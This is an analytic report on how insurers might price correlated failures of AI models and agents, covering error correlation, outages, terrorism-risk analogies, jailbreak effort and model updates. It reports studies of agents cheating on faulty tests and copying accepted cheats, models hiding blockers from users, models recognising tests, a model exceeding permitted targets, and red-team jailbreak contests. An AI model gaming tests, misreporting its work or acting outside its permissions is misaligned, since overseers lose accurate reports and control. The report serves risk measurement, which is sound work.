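They trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, this step raised the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. But accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. If m is the error rate, the chance that two copies are both wrong is

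P(both wrong) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

which fell from about 20% to 18%. The copies became much more alike and slightly less likely to fail together, so a higher correlation is not always more dangerous.

These correlations apply to copies that receive the same question. Most customers ask different questions, so their losses should be much less correlated. If two customers' agents received the same query 1.5% of the time and unrelated ones otherwise, a same-question correlation of 0.68 would become 0.68 × 0.015, or about 0.01. A million copies would then count as about 100 independent ones, rather than 1.4. How often customers face the same input matters as much as how similarly the copies respond to it. The choice of questions may also have raised the 0.68, because models probably learned many of the same misconceptions from their training data.

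Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

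Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also agree on those. These percentages also can't replace ρ in the formula, since they don't show how often both models are wrong. But Kim and colleagues also simulated a harm that depends on joint decisions. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent random rankings, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The 20% presumably includes some applicants who were unsuitable for the job, so not all of it reflects shared mistakes.

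Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation among older commercial models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Forecasters who all answered close to 50%, with small independent variations, would have highly correlated errors.

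Provider names are therefore a poor guide to independence. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested an alternative in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how similar each pair of models' answers were, since answers with similar patterns compress better together. After adjusting for length, meaning and ability, they found that pairs with less similar answers shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability. The method needs only the models' outputs, so an insurer could use it without developers' help, but Tieman and Markou have not tried it on agents.

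### When one agent copies another

Two agents may fail independently when tested alone but together when they can see each other's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code failed. An agent could report the problem or break its instructions by writing code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass.

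OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams whose shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated. The size of the effect depended on the model. In one experiment, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

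Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 34% went on to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours but wasn't told whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted correct code. When those honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

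The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so some of the first 11% must have had another reason to cheat. In a separate experiment, agents cheated more after seeing only honest solutions that had failed. The gap between 44% and 2% may therefore partly reflect agents responding to the same frustrating problem. The team experiments, which changed only what the record contained, are stronger evidence that agents copy one another.

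Because of contagion, an insurer can't estimate total failures by multiplying the failure rate of one agent tested alone by the number of agents. The rate also depends on who sees whose work and on what the other agents do. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not carry over to new work.

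### When the supplier stops working

During an outage, copies stop answering. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected OpenAI and Anthropic, along with police departments, schools and governments. A company with a backup AI provider may therefore still depend on a supplier that both providers share.

Loss figures for such events can be very unreliable. On 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made many of them unreachable. Some accounts put the cost at $5 billion to $15 billion, but Secure Blink, a cyber security website, gives that range as the loss per hour and attributes it to unnamed analysts.

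*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), by Cloudflare's chief executive, gives the outage's cause and timing but no estimate of losses. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare used to identify automated visitors. The file went out to machines across the network, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. The main disruption lasted about three hours. At $5 billion to $15 billion an hour, it would have cost $15 billion to $45 billion.

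Forrester's *Cloudflare’s Outage* estimates that affected businesses lost just over $250 million in total, including possible losses of $170 million for Shopify merchants. In ITPro's *The Cloudflare outage explained*, a Forrester analyst gives a range of $250 million to $300 million. These figures are more believable than the $5 billion to $15 billion range because Forrester names affected businesses and explains that it multiplied revenue per minute by the length of the outage. They may still be too high if shoppers came back later in the day. The larger range has no named source or method, so nobody should use it to calibrate a catastrophe model.

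Insured losses are also hard to estimate. After an outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million.

The Cloudflare outage also shows an advantage of sharing software. Once engineers had found the cause, they sent one corrected file to the whole network and most services recovered. Similarly, when customers reach a model through its developer, the developer can fix a fault for all of them at once. If a million companies each had a different fault, each would have to find and repair its own. Somebody will also probably report a shared fault soon, because even one too rare to show up in testing can occur many times a day in a busy service.

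A shared fault can therefore do more damage per day but last for fewer days. It ends sooner only if people notice the failures. An outage is obvious within minutes, while slightly wrong medical or financial advice could continue for months. The repair also has to work, and Waymo's repeated recalls show that it may not. And a developer can't repair copies of an open model that customers have downloaded and run themselves.

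### Is this a new kind of risk for insurers?

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that dependence on a few models is the only new barrier to insuring AI. Using public documents, they compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product that covers the combined losses when one model's failure affects many insurers' customers. There is no accepted trigger or severity scale on which to base a contract for model failure, whereas a hurricane contract can use the storm's name and measured wind speed. They also argue that the possible loss has no upper limit, and that no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover it.

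In 2025, however, analysts at Guy Carpenter concluded that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that catastrophe models usually cover, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. They expected AI to make ordinary cyber attacks more frequent and severe first. Two vendors of such models, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed that companies did not yet use AI widely enough, or depend on it for enough revenue, for its failure to be a catastrophe of that kind.

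Part of this disagreement is about definitions. CyberCube defines a single point of failure as an incident in shared technology that may disrupt many companies' operations. A model that gives thousands of companies the same bad advice might not interrupt any of their operations, but it could still lead to thousands of lawsuits. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that a Gallagher Re white paper warned of this broader danger, in which flaws in widely used models cause losses across industries and countries.

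Timing explains some of the rest, because Guy Carpenter's argument depended on how little companies relied on AI in 2025, and they have relied on it more since. CyberCube itself now lists dependence on shared models among its six families of AI loss. Even in 2025, Guy Carpenter's analysts accepted that losses could accumulate from a ChatGPT outage or a hidden flaw in a model that many companies had downloaded.

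Leung and colleagues overstate their case in two places. First, they write that every customer of a failed model would meet the conditions for a claim at once, but customers use the same technology differently. During the Cloudflare outage, some websites went down, while others on an older version of the software stayed up but could mistake real visitors for bots. Customers on that version who did not use the bot scores noticed nothing. Second, each policy has a limit, so the total insured loss cannot exceed the sum of those limits. That sum could still bankrupt an insurer, and the harm to society has no such cap.

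The disagreement is testable. Leung and colleagues say their view would gain support if insurers set special limits or exclusions for failures at AI providers. A large provider failure that caused widespread losses without disrupting the insurance market would count against it. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 caused widespread losses that insurers could absorb, but it crashed computers for a limited time rather than producing months of wrong decisions.

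### What evaluators could measure

A failure rate and a correlation can both come from the same test if evaluators ask each question many times. Let p be the elicitation probability for each prompt and m its average across prompts. For two copies that receive the same randomly chosen prompt and answer it independently,

ρ = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

Suppose three models each fail 1% of the time overall. The first has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, so the correlation ρ is 0. The second always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, so ρ is 1. The third fails half the time on 2% of prompts, so ρ is about 0.5. Angell and colleagues already estimate the failure probability p for individual prompts, so they could calculate ρ without more tests.

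Evaluators can compare two different models by counting the prompts on which both fail. Tieman and Markou distinguish two probabilities. The first is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is wrong. The second is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An insurer should usually care more about the first, because two different wrong answers can both cause losses. If two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts and share 40 of those failures, at least one fails on 160 prompts, and both fail on 40 of those 160, or 25%. If the failures were independent, the share would be about 5%.

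The same count works for two versions of one model. If an update leaves most of the old failures in place, customers who delay it are not a separate risk from those who install it at once. If the old and new versions fail on different prompts, releasing the update in stages would limit how many customers a new fault could affect.

Pairwise figures still leave out the tail, as the four patterns of loss showed. Evaluators who test ten models should therefore also report how many prompts make one model fail, how many make two fail, and so on up to all ten. Vaid recommends letting agents that work in teams see one another's graded work during the evaluation.

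None of these tests can show how often thousands of customers will send a model the same difficult input. Developers could estimate that from their records by counting how many customers make nearly identical requests on the same day.

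## What changes when users are trying to cause the failure?

Thousands of nearly identical requests on one day can also mean that someone has published a way around a model's safeguards. Ordinary users send whatever their work or curiosity suggests, so evaluators can treat their queries as random draws from a distribution. An attacker looks for the query most likely to cause a failure and may then share it. If q(x) is the share of ordinary queries with the wording x, and p(x) is the elicitation probability for that wording, then

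failure rate in ordinary use = Σ q(x) p(x)

failure rate for an attacker = the maximum of p(x) over every x the attacker can find

The share q(x) doesn't appear in the second line, so a flaw's rarity in ordinary use gives little protection against someone searching for it.

Suppose a particular query always triggers a flaw in a model, but only one in a billion queries is that query. Ten million random queries have about a 1% chance of including it, so a developer could reasonably ignore the risk. Then someone publishes the query, and 1,000 of the next ten million queries are copies, so the model fails 1,000 times. The query has become 100,000 times as common, but the 95% expected shortfall (ES) only allows for a query becoming up to 20 times as common.

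Users may also need fewer than a billion attempts to find the query if they can learn from each one. A lock with nine dials has a billion combinations, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 90 tries. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that users don't adapt in this way. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording can greatly raise the chance of failure.

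### Terrorism models

After September 2001, insurers had to deal with people who were trying to cause losses. Until then, US commercial policies had generally covered terrorism without listing it as a separate risk. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and most soon excluded terrorism or charged a great deal to cover it.

In Insurance Journal's *New Report Addresses Challenge of Modeling Terrorism Risk* (2002), John Major, an actuary at Guy Carpenter, contrasted terrorism with storms: "Storms will not change course after you build a seawall". In *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* (2002), Major proposed borrowing methods from wartime research, including game theory, which is used to work out what each side should do given what the other may do.

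Suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of $100 million at an office tower or $60 million at a shopping centre, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. An attacker who wants the largest expected loss chooses the tower, where the expected loss is $50 million. Guards then reduce the chance of success at the tower to 20%. If the threat to the tower were one that doesn't change targets in response to defences, such as a storm, the expected loss would fall to $20 million. But the attacker will switch to the shopping centre, so the expected loss falls only to $30 million.

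When defenders strengthen one target, terrorists may attack a less protected one instead. Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, calls this target substitution. Woo worked for Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which sold a terrorism model to insurers. His example is US embassies, which the government strengthened after the 1998 bombings. In Istanbul in 2003, terrorists scouted the American mission but bombed the British consulate and a bank instead. AI safeguards could shift attacks in the same way. If a developer blocks the approach that its red team used most, the remaining risk depends on the next-easiest approach, or on the least protected rival model.

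Woo also argues that large terrorist attacks don't occur at random, as hurricanes roughly do. Governments tighten security after each attack, which makes another less likely for a while. A successful attack on an AI model makes more attacks likely at first, because others can copy it easily. The risk falls only once the developer finds and fixes the flaw. Failures would therefore tend to come in bursts, which a yearly average would not show.

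### How well do these models work?

*Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) compares the three models that insurers commonly use. Each combines a list of possible targets with a list of attack types and gives every plausible pairing a yearly rate based on past incidents and expert opinion. The target lists range from about 7,000 entries in the RMS model to 1.3 million in the Sunstone model.

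Sunstone gives an attack from the past five years a weight of 0.65 and one from more than 25 years ago a weight of 0.02. Analysts can then raise or lower the resulting frequency by up to 20%. A third model, Touchstone, relies more on attackers' resources. Counterterrorism specialists estimate how much money, skill and time each step of a plot takes and how likely that step is to succeed, much as SaferAI's experts did for cyber attacks.

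Records of past incidents mostly contain attacks that went ahead, so foiled plots are largely missing. A fall in attacks could therefore mean fewer plots or better policing. Mitchell and Silke say that the models' projected losses differ significantly, but they had not yet run all three on the same set of buildings or compared them with actual losses. They suggest that insurers find the models good enough partly because there have been few large losses since 2001. (Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, which owns Sunstone, though the article criticises Sunstone at least as much as its rivals.)

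Researchers at RAND were more sceptical, writing in a 2014 study quoted by Kuykendall (2014) that terrorism models "cannot predict exposure to catastrophic terrorism". They argued that history shows how bad such attacks can be but not how likely they are, because terrorists' aims and abilities keep changing. RMS had replied to such doubts in a white paper covered by PropertyCasualty360 (2013), arguing that terrorism insurance really covers failures of counterterrorism, which are rare because Western governments work hard to prevent them.

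The RMS argument is reasonable for familiar plots, since police and intelligence agencies learn how often they stop them, but it is much weaker for a new kind of attack. Similarly, AI developers can measure how often known attacks get past a safeguard, but they can't predict when someone will invent a better attack.

An uncertain model can still help with a decision. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, used the RMS model to assess a proposed rule on travel documents at US land borders. With expected terrorism losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, the rule had to reduce the risk by 7% to 13% to justify its cost. If the true risk was half as large, the required reduction doubled to between 14% and 26%. Officials could then ask whether checking documents was likely to achieve that much. (RMS was a partner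 in the RAND centre that produced the paper.)

### Sharing or excluding the worst losses

Without waiting for better models, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing very large losses. LaTourrette and Clancy, in a 2014 policy brief for RAND, explain that the industry and its policyholders were then responsible for at least the first $27.5 billion of insured losses in a year. The release *Expiration of terrorism risk insurance act could hurt national security, study finds* (2014) explains that this threshold leaves the industry with losses it can model and protects it from those too uncertain to model. In the same release, Henry Willis, lead author on RAND's 2014 study, also warned of the models' limits.

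The programme was meant to end in 2005, after giving insurers time to learn to price the risk themselves, but Congress has kept renewing it. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reports that both chambers approved another seven years but disagreed on key thresholds. Some critics say government support has discouraged a private market from developing, while others say terrorism is still too unpredictable to insure without it. The renewals don't settle the argument, because insurers have reason to want the protection even if their models are good.

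Cyber insurers have relied more on exclusions. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike acts. New Jersey courts ruled in Merck's favour in 2021 and 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

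NotPetya also drew attention to "silent cyber", meaning cyber losses that fall under policies written without them in mind. Leung and colleagues report that Lloyd's responded by requiring property reinsurance contracts to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. Since 2023 Lloyd's has also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

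Such an exclusion depends on who carried out the attack, which investigators may never prove. It also limits what the insurer pays without making the attack less likely.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Customers can also respond to insurance in ways that make past losses a misleading guide to future ones. Moral hazard means people take less care once someone else will pay for the damage. Adverse selection means people who know they are high-risk are more eager to buy insurance. Suppose half of a group of firms expect to lose $10,000 a year and the other half $30,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. An annual premium of $20,000 covers the average loss. But if the safer firms find that too expensive and leave, the insurer loses an average of $10,000 a year on each firm that stays.

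Insurers reduce these problems by inspecting customers and making them pay part of each loss. Insurers can also have bad incentives. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan found that some very large insurers could "game" the terrorism programme by collecting large premiums while remaining responsible for only a small part of the claims.

AI developers have a similar incentive to do well on tests they already know. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 public prompts, and its developer trains it to handle 90 of those 100. The published failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the rate on new prompts could still be 10%. Choosing which results to publish is closer to adverse selection in its effect. If the true failure rate is 5% and a developer runs ten tests of 200 prompts each, the lowest result will average about 2.8% by chance.

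Evaluators can keep some prompts secret, replace them after use, and ask developers to decide in advance which results they will publish. Secrecy may not be enough, because models can show signs of recognising a test and may behave differently in deployment. OpenAI reported such signs in a 2026 system card.

### How much effort does an attack take?

Insurers have long judged security without knowing how often attacks happen. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates safes by how long they resist experts with tools. A safe rated TL-30 must withstand 30 minutes of working time, and insurers consider the rating when they decide how much to cover.

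Evaluators can measure the expert time or money needed to defeat an AI safeguard. In a test that Anthropic reported in early 2025, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. By the rule of three, that suggests at most about one success per 1,000 hours. In a public contest, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a revised version. Four passed all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak.

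The two results are consistent, but an average over many people is a poor guide to the best attacker, who may need far fewer hours. It also measures only the cost of the first success. If an expert needs 40 hours at $100 an hour, the attack costs $4,000, or $4 each if 1,000 people share it. Developers should therefore also report how quickly they notice and fix a successful attack.

Effort ratings can also go out of date. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that a shortage of skilled attackers has helped keep cyber risk manageable, and that AI is now removing this limit. If so, a safeguard that takes a human expert 40 hours to defeat may take much less time with an AI agent's help, and evaluators should also test how long it lasts against an expert using one.

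### Predicting the thousandth attempt

Many attackers simply keep trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many harmful requests will succeed at least once in N attempts, using results from a smaller number, n. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When n and N are large,

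share still refused after N attempts ≈ share still refused after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The researchers estimate α from how the number of successes varies between requests. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so the share still refused falls slowly. (The paper says the reverse at one point, but the formula is clear.) If the model still refuses half the requests after 100 attempts, and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is

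0.5 × (100/1,000)^0.4 ≈ 0.20

About 80% of the requests would then have succeeded.

A simpler method treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. If a request fails all 100 attempts, the method predicts that it will never succeed. But by the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 3%, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attacks, two models and two automatic judges. With 100 attempts per request, their method's forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Their method's largest error was about six points. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high, though most were only slightly low.

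The number of attempts also affected which attack looked most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the 15th. A test that allows one attempt per request could therefore lead a developer to defend against the wrong attack.

The same formula can estimate how many attempts are needed for 95% of requests to succeed. In three examples, the forecasts based on 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The number of attempts is a useful measure of effort, although the last example hardly required any extrapolation.

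These forecasts cover an attacker who repeats one method, not one who learns from each refusal or switches to a better one. The largest extrapolation from 100 attempts was only tenfold, and both models were old by 2026. The formula also implies that every request will eventually succeed, so it would overestimate the risk if a safeguard blocked some requests completely.

### Limits that hold against any attacker

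A worst-case bound doesn't require predicting what an attacker will do. For example, an agent with no access to private data can't leak any, however clever the attacker is. Leung and colleagues argue that an agent is exploitable by design if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information outside the company, and that such an agent needs controls before it needs insurance.

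Financial losses can be limited too, as long as the limit applies to the total across all the accounts an attacker could reach. Suppose an agent can spend at most $500 from each customer's account, and defeating its safeguards costs $4,000. Attacking one account would lose the attacker money, but an attack that works on more than eight accounts would be profitable. Dangerous information has no comparable limit, because a developer can't control what someone does with an answer. A worst-case bound on that harm would be too large to help much.

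### Attackers who do not adapt

Insurers have long covered burglary even though burglars choose their targets. Thousands of burglars acting separately produce a fairly steady number of claims. Woo accepts that minor terrorist acts may also happen more or less at random, though large ones do not. Much misuse of AI may also come from people who try a request once or copy something they found online, and the frequency of this kind of misuse is still informative.

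Suppose 100,000 of ten million queries are attempts at misuse. Of these, 99,000 use familiar approaches that work 2% of the time, and 1,000 come from skilled attackers who succeed half the time. The familiar approaches produce 1,980 successes and the skilled attackers 500, so a frequency estimate based on familiar approaches would capture about 80% of the successes. But if each success by a skilled attacker did ten times as much damage as one by a familiar approach, the estimate would miss more than 70% of the harm.

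Developers have better data for such estimates than terrorism modellers do. Their logs can include both refused and successful requests, so they can count how often people try a known attack and how often it works, though they will miss successful attacks that nobody has recognised.

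## How long does a risk estimate stay valid as models and uses change?

A count of how often a known attack works describes one version of a model and the people who were using it at the time. Actuaries also have to work from records of conditions that have since changed. They typically correct for this by trending, which means multiplying old losses by an estimate of how much costs and frequencies have changed.

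Suppose the figures in Werner and Modlin's example, a 5% claim frequency and a $3,000 average claim, came from 2024, and the insurer is pricing one-year policies that it will sell throughout 2027. The average old loss happened in the middle of 2024 and the average new one will happen at the end of 2027, so the trend has to cover 3.5 years. If claims get 5% more expensive and 2% rarer each year,

expected loss = $150 × 1.05^3.5 × 0.98^3.5 ≈ $166

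If costs really rise by 8% a year, the right answer is about $183 and the insurer has undercharged by 9%. An ordinary loading can absorb an error of that size.

### How fast is AI changing?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would double ten times in three years, a 1,024-fold increase.

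The pace seems fairly well measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a 10% error in the doubling time also compounds, so a projected 1,024 could be anywhere from about 550 to 2,200.

An actuary couldn't use any of these numbers as a trend factor for losses, because a longer task is not a proportionately larger harm. Equal multiples of task length are not even equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. (The irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, so it matters less for current models, which are far beyond that.)

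Performance at work may also lag behind the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's task-length measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The projections come from another benchmark index rather than METR's own tests, so errors in the conversion may explain some of the gap. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that losses will follow the benchmark trend.

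Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, so the January forecast now looks about right, though METR had changed the tasks in between because the old ones had become too easy. In May METR had also added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

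### The model is only one of the things that change

Consider an agent that handles refunds. It does 10,000 runs a month, 0.1% of them go wrong, and each failure costs $500, for an expected loss of $5,000 a month. Over the following year:

| What changes | Example | Effect on expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A new version fails half as often | × 0.5 |
| Its tools | It can now send payments instead of only drafting them, so fewer mistakes are caught | × 2 |
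| Its users | Four times as many customers use it | × 4 |
| The stakes | The company extends it to business accounts with larger invoices | × 3 |

The expected loss is now $60,000 a month, twelve times as much, although the model is twice as reliable. A new safety score would show only the improvement in the top row. The growth in use is plausible, since Trout and colleagues report that business spending on advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025.

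Separating the four changes helps because an insurer can learn about them in different ways. Developers can count runs, and customers know what permissions they have granted. Only a change in the model requires new tests of its behaviour.

Those tests usually give mixed results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, compares two new models with their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduce it.

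Scores hardly moved on most of the alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that level scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone don't support that conclusion. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so an unchanged score is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than it would be for a car.

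### How much of the old record should count?

When an insurer has only a little data on one customer, it combines them with data on similar customers. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published the usual formula in 1967:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of observations of the customer, and Z is the credibility of that record. The constant k is the variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the true rates within the class. The more customers in the class differ, the smaller k is, and the fewer observations it takes for a customer's own record to outweigh the class rate.

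Suppose a class of similar AI agents causes a loss in 0.1% of runs on average, and the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The variance of a single run is about 0.001 and the variance between agents is 0.001², so k is about 1,000. One agent has had 2 losses in 9,000 runs, or 0.022%. Its Z is 0.9, and the estimate is

0.9 × 0.022% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.03%

Then the developer replaces the underlying model. If the old record no longer counts, n drops to zero and the estimate returns to 0.1%, more than three times its previous value. After 1,000 runs of the new version without a loss, Z is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.05%. At 1,000 runs a week, Z takes nine weeks to return to 0.9, so it never reaches that level if a new version arrives every six weeks.

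Starting again from zero is probably too strict, because successive versions share training data, instructions and tools. Let r be the correlation, across many agents, between the true loss rate before an update and the rate after it. If the update leaves the average and spread of the class unchanged, the best weight for the old record is r × Z. With r at 0.5, the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.45:

0.45 × 0.022% + 0.55 × 0.1% ≈ 0.065%

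The 9,000 old runs now narrow the estimate only as much as about 290 runs of the new version would. Even an unlimited number of old runs would be worth only 333 new ones. Modest doubt about whether the versions behave alike therefore removes most of the value of a long record. This applies to the records of driverless cars too, because their software keeps changing.

Testers can estimate r by running both versions of many agents on the same tasks, and r will differ between types of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. An insurer who applied the older model's record on that failure to GPT-6 Astra would have greatly overestimated the risk. The insurer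 could have applied most of GPT-6 Astra's alignment results to GPT-6.2 without much harm, but not those on reporting obstacles.

If most agents in a class use the same model, one update changes them all on the same day, and the class rate becomes as outdated as the record it was meant to replace. Car insurers can fall back on a class rate because one driver's new habits don't change anyone else's.

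Trout and colleagues argue that insurers' usual approach, offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate, won't work for AI because the data will always lag behind. They also expect insurers with a large stock of old claims to lose that advantage quickly. This is convincing for the frequency of failures, which depends on the model version, but less so for their severity, because notifying customers about leaked records or defending a lawsuit costs much the same whichever model caused the problem. Old claims can therefore still help insurers estimate what a failure will cost after they no longer help predict how often it will happen.

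### Claims that arrive after the model has gone

Even the current version's record is incomplete, because people take time to notice harm and to claim for it. Insurers hold reserves for claims "incurred but not reported". Suppose half of the claims for a year's incidents have usually arrived by the end of that year. If 40 have arrived by then, the insurer expects 80 in total and reserves money for the other 40.

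The method needs a history of how quickly claims arrive, which a new AI product doesn't have. Suppose a model will eventually cause ten claims, and each has an independent 5% chance of arriving within three months. The chance that none arrives in that time is about 60%. A clean record at three months would therefore be weak evidence about the model's risk, and by then its developer may be about to replace it.

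Asbestos is the insurance industry's worst case of delayed claims. The diseases it causes often appear 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in the fibres. Insurers had covered manufacturers for injuries that happened during the policy year, however much later the victim claimed, so policies from the 1950s were still producing claims in the 1990s. Asbestos and pollution claims contributed heavily to losses of about £8 billion at Lloyd's between 1988 and 1992. The early warning was medical evidence. By 1930, decades before the lawsuits, British factory inspectors had reported lung disease among asbestos workers.

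The delays in chatbot lawsuits have been much shorter so far. A 14-year-old in Florida took his own life in February 2024, and that October his mother sued Character.AI, blaming the company's chatbot, which he had been talking to. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death, which they blamed on ChatGPT. Even in those four months the product changed, because OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model he had used, as ChatGPT's default about three weeks before the suit.

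Nobody knows whether AI also has harms that take decades to appear. Software written by AI could plausibly cause harm several years after it is written, because a security flaw can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Insurers responded to long delays in claims partly by selling "claims-made" policies, which pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force. These policies make the insurer's costs easier to predict, but somebody else pays for harm that is claimed after the policy ends.

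### When the hazard itself drifts

Extreme value theory (EVT) can allow for gradual change by letting its parameters depend on time. In the generalized Pareto distribution, for example, the scale β could grow steadily:

log β(t) = b₀ + b₁t

The number of losses above the threshold can also have a trend. Analysts usually keep the tail index ξ fixed because it is hard to estimate even when the loss distribution is stable.

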